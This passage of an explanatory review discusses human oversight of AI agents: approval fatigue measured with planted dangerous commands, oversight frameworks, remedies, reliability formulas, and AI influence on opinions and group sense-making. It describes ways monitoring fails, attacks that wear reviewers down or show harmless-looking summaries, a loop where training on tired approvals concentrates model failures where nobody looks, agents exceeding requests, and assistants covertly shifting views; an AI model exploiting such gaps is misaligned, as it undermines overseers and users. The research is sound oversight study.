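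Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users stay in the loop by approving each step, while experienced users move onto the loop and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because users already had what they needed. People who find the agent unhelpful may also give up long before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from new users in more than practice.

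Step-by-step control was also less common in harder work. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each action gets less practical as the number of steps grows.

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97 percent of requests for permission to act. As with the Spanish police, a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. A research company hired them for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what.

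The testers stopped dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to the software would barely have helped, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

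Anthropic used these results to argue for its own feature, which it made the default for most individual and team users that month. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose database is at risk. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop. Still, someone who rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the average tester would have approved more than half of them.

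Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time, which is consistent with approval fatigue. An attacker could exploit these habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

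Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they will refuse more. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

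The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with rules than among people who judged every action. People with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

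Eighteen requests in a day is a light load, so we can learn little about fatigue from Yan's experiment. It suggests that approving each action can work tolerably well when requests are few and easy to understand. An unwanted purchase, for example, is easier to recognise than a destructive line of code.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Tired people recover after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents can also do lasting damage, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to agents. As people's skills fade from disuse, they depend on the agent more and practise even less.

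Caseworkers lose their skills because they no longer do the work themselves, so it is slightly odd to blame supervision, as the slogan does, when supervising is the part of the job they still do. A caseworker who handed her claims to an agent and never looked at them again would lose her skills at least as fast as one who supervised it.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop between tired people and the training of agents. Developers often use user reactions, including approvals, to improve their models. If an exhausted user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the approval can count as a success. Training then favours smooth plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals is even less informative. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval no longer means that someone checked. If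 a model learned which failures people tend to miss, its failures could also become concentrated where nobody looks.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and give reasons to expect it, but they don't measure it in a deployed agent. The first step has the best support because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. Testing the rest would require training one agent on approvals people gave while fresh and another on approvals they gave while tired, then checking whether people miss more of the second agent's errors.

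There are different kinds of evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI. The best-known study, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* cites, concerns colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

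A fall of six percentage points is serious if the AI caused it. However, the study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between the two periods. It also measured how well doctors worked without the AI rather than how well they caught its mistakes.

A later experiment provides stronger causal evidence, but about learning a skill rather than losing one. In early 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior programmers used an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The quiz included reading code and finding faults in it, which someone overseeing a programming agent has to do. But the quiz followed a single short session, so the results can't show how months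 of work with an agent would affect these skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who write essays with a language model. This is hard to interpret, because someone who does less of the writing may well use less of the brain for it, which needn't make them a worse writer.

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it harder to understand and fix code that an agent had written. But this doesn't show that they had become worse at understanding code in general, since a developer would have some of the same trouble with a colleague's code. It is plausible that months of delegation make people worse at overseeing agents, but these studies don't establish it.

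Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that judging the documents a search engine returns is different from authorising an agent's actions while keeping track of a whole plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. The usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users click faster but also interrupt more, though this doesn't mean they interrupt at the right moments.

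Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but people need attention and skill to use an explanation, and redesigning the screen can't shorten a shift or change a manager's targets.

The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can train models to do reliably what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that the training often relies on human ratings, which are a poor guide if the raters are tired or easily swayed by fluent text. This is a good reply to anyone who expects human ratings to make models reliable. But Mitchell and colleagues also observe that developers increasingly replace human ratings with feedback from AI. This weakens the feedback loop in their argument, because approvals from tired people can do less damage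 if less of the training depends on them.

### Who should watch what?

If one person can't follow everything an agent does, an organisation can divide up the monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and offers a framework for doing this. It separates the task layer (the work itself, with its AI, users and workplace rules) from the oversight layer (the people, tools and procedures for monitoring that work and intervening in it). The same person can have a role in both, as the caseworker does.

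The oversight layer has at least three levels. At the real-time level, the caseworker stops the agent before it emails the wrong employer. At the systemic level, a developer sees that the agent often confuses employers with similar names, and changes how it searches. At the compliance level, an officer checks whether the agency is meeting its legal and contractual duties, and can insist on changes. People at each level can pass problems to another level. If the caseworker reports the wrong email as well as correcting it, the developer may be able to prevent similar mistakes.

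The framework also grades how much an organisation is asking of its overseers:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of what it can do.
- **Error detection:** a person notices when the AI's output or behaviour is wrong and decides whether to override it.
- **Synergy:** a person overrides the AI when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right.

Approving an agent's actions one by one is error detection, the grade at which Anthropic's testers did so badly. Handover is easier for the person if the agent stops by itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But pausing only helps if the agent does it at the right moments. An agent about to email the wrong employer won't ask for help if it is confident it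 has the right one. Anthropic's counts don't measure whether Claude Code's pauses were well timed.

The seminar's participants turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose gaps in an oversight plan, but the exercise didn't measure whether using it helped anyone catch more errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of several interacting agents, which may need built-in limits on what they can do.

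### Which remedies have people tested on agents?

Dividing up the work doesn't keep people alert. Mitchell and colleagues collected remedies for inattention, mostly from research on older kinds of automation and on how people use computers. They propose using several together, but their position paper reports no trials of its own.

| Remedy | How it is supposed to work | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
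| Strategic friction | The person has to think before the agent continues | Ordinary approval requests did badly in Anthropic's experiment; Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of more demanding kinds |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a piece of work, and the person reviews all its changes together | Indirect: users reject plans much more often than single actions |
| Planted errors | The organisation inserts known mistakes and sees who catches them | Anthropic's experiment used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
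| Rotation | People change tasks before their attention fades | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Unaided practice | People regularly do the work without the agent | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |
| Role separation | The person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it | Mitchell and colleagues report no trial |

One way to add friction is to ask the caseworker which employer she expects the agent to contact before showing her its choice. Another is to ask what assumption her approval rests on. Both are forms of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results when people judged AI advice. Nobody could answer such questions 200 times a day, so an organisation would have to save them for actions that are hard to undo.

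There may be few enough irreversible actions for a person to check each one carefully. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its business customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If that held for the worker whose agent takes 600 actions a day, about five would need real thought, and two hours of checking would allow roughly 24 minutes for each. This is optimistic, because Claude classified the actions and looked at each one separately, and a series of reversible changes can still be impossible to undo as a whole. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action, which would help people pick out the ones that need thought.

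Batch review suits the reversible actions. If the caseworker sees the agent's email, the employer's reply and the corrected record side by side, she can spot a mismatch that she would not have seen in any single request. But by then the email has already been sent. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions, which suggests that they engage more with larger units of work. However, they may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one rather than because they found a mistake.

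When someone misses a planted error, the organisation could give them a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the agent too, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that the file is missing. Organisations could also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge staff. Staff who know they are being timed may also learn to wait twenty seconds before they click.

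Rotation deals with attention that fades over hours, while unaided practice is meant to preserve skills over months. The agency might have each caseworker settle a few claims a week by hand, though this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills may fade without such practice, but it doesn't show how much practice would preserve them.

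**Role separation** has a less obvious drawback. The caseworker wants her payslips, so she has a reason to approve any action that gets them. A colleague with no stake in the claim would be more detached, but would know less about it and have to read the file first. Having a colleague review actions may be worthwhile for the five irreversible ones, but hardly for the other 595.

### How good does the reviewer have to be?

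Whatever mix of remedies an organisation chooses, it needs to know whether the person and the agent together are reliable enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method, READY, that includes the reviewer's success rate in the calculation. They work mainly at the AI company Scale AI. In the simplest version, the agent finishes every case, and those in which it is least confident go to a person:

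reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the agent settles alone, and *a* is the share of those it gets right. The reviewer's success rate, *h*, is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Suppose the agent settles 70 percent of benefit claims alone and gets 85 percent of them right. A caseworker reviews the other 30 percent, and 90 percent of those end up right. Together they get

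0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.865

or 86.5 percent of claims right. Now suppose the agent's answer was right in only half of the claims it sent for review. If the caseworker approved everything, *h* would be 0.5 and the total would fall to 74.5 percent, exactly what the agent would have achieved without her.

The agency can also work backwards. If it needs 80 percent of claims to be right, the caseworker's success rate must be at least

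(0.8 − 0.595) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.68.

READY reports a break-even figure of this kind, but its method is stricter than this calculation because it requires statistical evidence from cases that were not used to choose which claims to review. An agency that knows its break-even figure can test whether its staff reach it, which is more useful than a promise that someone reviews the difficult cases.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Without human review, GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5 percent. To raise accuracy to 76 percent, people would have to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. An agent that is better at flagging its doubtful answers needs less human review, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

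In this trial, though, no clinician reviewed the cases that the agents passed on to people. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would succeed 90 percent of the time, and they say their results depend on that rate. They also checked how other rates would change the results, and READY can use measured rates. But a single fixed rate leaves out the possibility that reviewers get worse as they get more cases to review, which is the worry about approval fatigue.

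If the agency sent half of all claims for review, the agent might get 90 percent of the remaining half right, because it would keep only the easiest ones. If the extra work cut the caseworkers' success rate to 70 percent, the total would be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8

which is lower than the 86.5 percent they achieved when they reviewed fewer claims. These numbers are invented, but an agency could find its own. It could plant test claims both first thing in the morning and at the end of a long afternoon, and compare the caseworkers' results before deciding how many claims to send them.

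## Does AI change how people interpret things together?

AI can change how people interpret things, often without their noticing. In experiments, biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, and people who took ideas from the same model produced more similar work. There is less evidence about groups interpreting something together, and most of it comes from short experiments.

Researchers can't calculate a catch rate when there is no known correct answer, as with the question of whether the team's dispute was about testing or about who could postpone the launch. Instead, they compare people's views with their earlier views, or with the views of similar people who had no AI. Either comparison can detect a change but can't show whether it was for the worse. For example, the engineer's colleagues might change their minds after reading the AI's summary because they rightly conclude that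 they had misunderstood the argument.

### Negotiating what "good" means

*What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied how people settle the meaning of everyday words with a conversational agent. It drew on symbolic interactionism, a sociological theory that, like participatory sense-making, holds that meaning arises through interaction. Twenty participants had a scripted conversation, and another 16 talked more freely with a language model.

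In the scripted study, participants chose a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The agent proposed that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 of the 20 agreed. It then told them that the friend loved baking and that a local bakery was offering a sourdough class, which wasn't thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class.

They also planned a memorable party for a relative. The agent suggested that "memorable" meant "crowded", and all 20 rejected this. When it added that the relative preferred small gatherings with close friends, 16 worked that into their plans.

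Habibi and colleagues report that some participants rejected a definition from the agent but later included traces of it in their own. They conclude that an AI can influence what people mean even when it fails to persuade them. One participant in the freer study first described a memorable party as a celebration of a personal achievement. After the agent suggested a party for a best friend's marriage, the participant began talking about making guests feel welcome.

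It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the AI. The agent supplied new facts, and a person who mentioned the baking might have had the same effect. Habibi and colleagues describe no comparison group that would test this. Changing a plan because a friend likes baking is also just considerate, and someone who picks the class for this friend may still think that a good day out is a thrilling one.

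The agent didn't always adopt people's meanings, either. Of the 11 people who completed the survey after the freer study, four felt it had failed to follow their definitions. One participant described its repeated suggestions as "forcing".

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Experiments on writing assistants have control groups, so they give better evidence that the AI caused the change. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

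*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, and some saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words that favoured it. Afterwards, the opinions of those who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help.

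About 30 percent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of the words it suggested, but their opinions shifted too. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so the arguments don't explain the whole shift.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group didn't. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

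*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how AI suggestions can influence what people write. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, and played back a recording of each session to prompt their memories. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often before they had finished forming a thought. Writers then stopped composing and judged whether they agreed with the suggestion. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

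These writers felt in control because they could reject or delete anything. By Baum and Laux's definition, they were in the loop, since no suggestion entered the text unless they accepted it. But the suggestions also influenced what they wrote about. When Bhat and colleagues analysed logs from 1,291 participants in the 2023 experiment, they found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were much more likely to write about it, even after accounting for the suggested text they had accepted. This may partly be because an assistant continues what the writer has already begun, so the writer's topic also affects the suggestions.

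The researchers built these assistants to be biased and measured only short-term effects. An ordinary assistant may have a weaker slant, or different slants on different subjects.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on medical decisions. People followed fewer incorrect suggestions, and picked up less of the AI's bias, when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong instead of how often it was right. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had read that its training data favoured the party they opposed.

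The difference may arise because people in those experiments faced a separate adviser whose claims they could treat as someone else's, whereas autocomplete appears in the middle of a person's own sentence. No experiment here tested that explanation. Becoming harder to persuade also isn't always an improvement. In the ChatGPT experiment, the researchers had told the model to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among economists, so the warning may have led some people to dismiss good arguments.

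The council in the car park case could have this problem before its agents read the letters. If many of the 400 residents had used the same writing assistant to write them, it might have introduced the phrase "antisocial behaviour". The agents would then find agreement that the assistant had partly created.

### Do people end up with fewer ideas between them?

If an assistant suggests the same few ideas to everyone, people may become more alike without being persuaded of a particular view. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested this with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote and explained four metaphors in English, on subjects such as the most boring class they had sat through.

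One group had no AI. A second group saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could use, change or ignore them. The third group thought of their own metaphors first, and the AI then suggested ways to explain them.

To measure variety, Dong and Yakura used software that turns each metaphor into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored each metaphor's similarity to the average of all the others on the same subject in the same condition. Higher scores mean less variety, and a score of 1 would mean a metaphor pointed in the same direction as the average.

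| Writers | No AI | AI supplied metaphors | AI helped explain writers' own metaphors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When the AI supplied metaphors, the results became more alike. Non-native speakers had been the more varied group, but that difference was no longer detectable. When people thought of their own metaphors first, the variety in their results was statistically indistinguishable from that of writers without AI.

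This seems encouraging for anyone who wants people to form their own reading first, but it applies only to the ideas. When Dong and Yakura also compared the explanations, the work of people who had started with their own metaphors was, like that of other AI users, more alike than the work of people without AI. A resident who thinks of the youth club herself and asks an AI to polish her letter would keep her idea, but her letter might sound like everyone else's. Agents that sort letters by wording could then miss what was different about it.

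People still have a reason to accept the AI's ideas. On average, independent judges rated metaphors as more fitting and better explained when the writers had seen the AI's suggestions. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss (2026)* describes the same pattern in earlier research on stories and brainstorming, where AI helped individuals but made their output more similar. Each resident writing to the council might reasonably want a better letter, even if the council then hears a narrower range of views.

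Dong and Yakura also had three language models simulate the writers. They gave the models each participant's background, including age, education and first language, and asked them to do the same task. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The best model produced about 75 percent of the variety of people writing without AI. A council that asked a model to imagine its residents' views would probably get a narrower range than if it asked the residents, though short metaphors are a limited test of this.

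AI doesn't always make groups worse at exploring ideas. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search (2026)* reports that groups combining people with agents built on Gemini 2.5 had an advantage, partly because their members were different. Dong and Yakura's writers worked separately, so they couldn't benefit from each other's differences. An AI may add variety when it joins a group as one unusual member, and reduce it when everyone privately consults the same AI.

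### What happens when AI joins a group?

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether an AI's influence lasts into conversations between people. In one experiment, participants answered customer complaints with ChatGPT, which had instructions to be either empathic or formal. They then discussed the work face to face with another person. People who do the same task share some vocabulary anyway, so the researchers looked for words specific to the AI. The AI's language carried over into the conversation.

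In the other experiment, teams of three or four people solved a problem with a voice assistant. The assistant influenced the teams' language, what members paid attention to, and how far they shared an understanding of the task. Across the two experiments, Riedl and colleagues found effects even when the AI was no longer present or people reported little trust in it.

If the assistant described the launch dispute as a disagreement over "testing thresholds", colleagues might still be using that phrase at lunch. But people can use a term without agreeing with it. For example, a resident may say "antisocial behaviour" only to argue that it is the wrong description.

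Adding more AI agents to a group can change who leads it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups (2026)* varied the proportion of agents in groups trying to agree on how to express things. When there were few agents, people led the group to a consensus. Groups with an intermediate share of agents had trouble agreeing, while groups with many agents again agreed strongly, but on the agents' conventions. Human-led groups used more concrete expressions that drew on shared real-world comparisons, while agent-led groups used more abstract ones.

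At first, people resisted expressions from partners they thought were AI, but they gradually gave in to pressure to conform. The agents had an advantage because they started with similar expressions and changed them little, rather like the committed minority in the naming game.

This is a problem for Quadrangulation, whose basic structure has two agents and one human. The agents may need the human to finish, but the human could still adopt the agents' terms. A council that invited one resident to join its three agents would run the same risk. It might do better to let several residents talk to each other before the agents contribute.

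### Asking an AI what to think

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

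A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each of these problems:

- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to believe something false, for example because the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the AI, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
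- Action distortion: the user hands over actions that express their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two were less common, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

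Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent a message drafted by the AI and then written that "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never go back and tell the AI.

Potential reality distortion most often concerned what other people think or feel. A user might describe a quarrel with a partner, and the AI might declare that the partner is clearly a narcissist. The partner isn't there to object, so the user and the AI can settle what the quarrel meant on their own.

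Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. But ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false. A developer who relied on ratings to detect disempowerment could therefore miss some of the worst cases.

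These figures are rough. More than 95 percent of the classifications were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe", but a model could call a mild case moderate and still meet this standard, and the 8 percent figure depends on where the line between mild and moderate falls. Potential for harm also doesn't mean that harm occurred. For example, someone who struggles to write to an estranged brother may use an AI's draft because it expresses what they want to tell him.

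### Can an AI help with interpretation without taking it over?

This question matters to qualitative researchers because their job is to interpret interviews, diaries and observations. In 2025, Tanisha Jowsey, Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke and others published a statement rejecting generative AI for reflexive qualitative research, with more than 400 signatories. In this kind of research, analysts use their own experience and position to develop an interpretation, and examine how these affect it. Two analysts could find different themes in the car park letters and both do good work.

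The signatories argue that a language model can't make meaning in this way and that such research should remain a human practice. They also object to AI's environmental harms and to the exploitation of workers who help build it.

Researchers who use AI can reply that they treat its output as a prompt for their own interpretation. GCDI's *Human in the Loop*, a post from the City University of New York, defends a similar division of labour, in which the machine identifies patterns and people question and interpret them. It proposes "interpretive checkpoints", where people from several disciplines review results for meaning as well as accuracy. It also calls for the communities under study to help interpret the results, so that researchers aren't the only humans in the loop.

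The statement's first argument is strong against letting a model write the analysis. If reflexive analysis means that the researcher does the interpreting, an analysis delegated to a model isn't reflexive. The argument is weaker against a researcher who reads all 400 letters, develops her own themes, and then asks a model which letters don't fit. She may reject most of its answers and still go back to a letter she had read too quickly.

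Defenders of AI have to show that researchers keep interpreting after they see the model's output. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed also felt in charge, but they received suggestions every few seconds, whereas a researcher can choose when to consult a model. The two sides could test part of their disagreement by giving analysts the same interviews, showing some the model's themes before they read and others after, and comparing what they find.

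### What would count as taking part?

In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) argues that designers should preserve "interpretive flexibility" because people facing a complicated problem have to work out together what the problem is before they can choose a solution. The paper proposes a research agenda and doesn't test a system. For the council or the engineer's team, this might mean that people record their own interpretations first, that the shared account shows their disagreements, and that their objections can change that account.

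Recording one's own reading first has the most evidence behind it. Dong and Yakura's results suggest that it protects the variety of ideas in a group. But it doesn't stop people from changing their minds. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their own answer about 33 percent of the time. Williams-Ceci's participants also shifted, even though they had given their opinions weeks before they wrote. So the council would need to keep residents' first accounts as well as their final ones, to tell whether residents changed their minds before or after reading the agents' version.

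None of these experiments tested whether keeping disagreement visible helps. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave weight to dissenting critiques, but readers of a merged statement may not be able to tell who disagreed or why. Researchers could test whether that matters by giving some teams a single summary and others a summary that lists the competing accounts, then asking everyone a week later what the dispute was about.

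There is also little evidence on whether objections change a shared account. Grok's record on Community Notes is discouraging, since it adopted hardly any suggestions that made value judgements. In a proper test, the engineer would object to the summary, and researchers would check whether the revised version includes the question of who could postpone the launch. They would then need to attend the team's next meeting, because correcting the summary does little for the engineer if the manager still plans the whole discussion around testing.

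## Should people take part where AI alone does better?

Where an AI judges better than people do, involving a person in every decision can make the decisions worse, so an organisation that wanted only accuracy would leave people out. But there are reasons besides accuracy for people to take part. Someone may be owed a human decision, people may disagree about what the right decision would be, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them.

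### What does an extra person cost?

Suppose the benefits software gets 90 percent of claims right by itself, but only 88 percent once caseworkers review its suggestions. Such a drop is plausible, since in most experiments people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. An agency with 100,000 claims a year would then make 2,000 more wrong decisions. If each review takes ten minutes, it would also pay for nearly 17,000 hours of work. Claimants bear most of the mistakes, so it is hard to defend the reviews as helping them.

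People may want the power to intervene even when they use it badly. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people a prediction task and let them choose between an algorithm's recommendation and another participant's. The two sources were equally accurate, and people chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. That share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation. However, they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, and the final decisions got worse.

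Human review can also give false assurance. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI, and its wrong answers affected their judgements. An agency that cites such reviewers as its safeguard is promising claimants a protection they may not have, which was Green's complaint about oversight policies.

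### When can a person and an AI beat both?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give a mathematical answer. In their basic model, every question has two possible answers, one of them right. The person and the AI each give an answer and a level of confidence, and a rule, such as following whoever is more confident, combines these into a joint answer. The model treats the evidence each of them has as a signal blurred by random noise.

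Two things then matter: how often the person and the AI go wrong on the same cases, and how reliably each one's confidence indicates that its answer is right.

If *h* is the person's error rate, *m* the machine's and *r* the correlation between their errors, the share of cases that both get wrong is

*h* × *m* + *r* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*)).

For a caseworker who is right 80 percent of the time and software that is right 90 percent of the time, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12*r*. Over 100 claims:

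| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Software right when they disagree | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 26 | 18 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 92% |
| 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90% |

The last column assumes that somebody always knows whom to believe. In practice, the pair can go only by confidence. The caseworker in the first row might feel sure of herself in 6 of the 8 disagreements where she is right, but in only 3 of the 18 where she is wrong. Following her instead of the AI whenever she feels sure would then gain six right answers and lose three, bringing the pair to 93 percent. If she felt sure in half the disagreements regardless of who was right, the same rule would gain four and lose nine, and the pair would fall to 85 percent.

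As the correlation rises, the possible gain shrinks and becomes harder to achieve. To beat the software, the rule has to settle more than 18 of 26 disagreements correctly in the first row and more than 12 of 14 in the second.

Guo and colleagues show that above some level of correlation, no rule of this kind can beat the better of the two. The third row is an obvious case, because the caseworker is never right when the software is wrong. But in their model, the gains can disappear before that point. If both struggle with the same claims, they tend to disagree on claims where both are close to guessing, so neither one's confidence helps much in choosing between them. The best rule is then to follow the software every time.

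That level is hard to determine for a particular agency. The paper's short formula for it is exact only for two equally good judges who do barely better than chance, although the paper also illustrates it with judges who are right 75 or 80 percent of the time. The general pattern has better support. Among 4,000 pairings of people and AI models on an image-labelling task, pairs below the calculated limit beat their better member by 4.2 percentage points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could be chance.

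The proof covers only the combining of finished answers. Guo and colleagues exclude discussions in which people and AI come up with new answers, and their model assumes each person's self-knowledge stays constant, although tiredness could change it. The result is therefore a strong argument against asking a caseworker for a second opinion on a form the software has already read, but a much weaker one against letting her phone the claimant. The call could give her information the software lacks and make her errors less like the software's.

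### Are some decisions owed to people by people?

A claimant could accept that the software is more accurate than any caseworker and still object to its decision. The objection would be that whoever refuses someone public money exercises power over them, and should be able to give reasons, hear a reply and answer for the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient" for a public agency, whose authority also rests on lawful rules, stated reasons, participation and review.

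*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested whether applicants care about procedure for its own sake. In the study, 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
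| A human makes the final decision, with AI suggestions or after AI screening | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| There is an independent audit for bias | 6.8 points |

These applicants valued a human decision about as much as a large cut in errors. The value they placed on a review hardly changed as the error rate rose from 10 to 30 percent. If they had wanted a review only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them.

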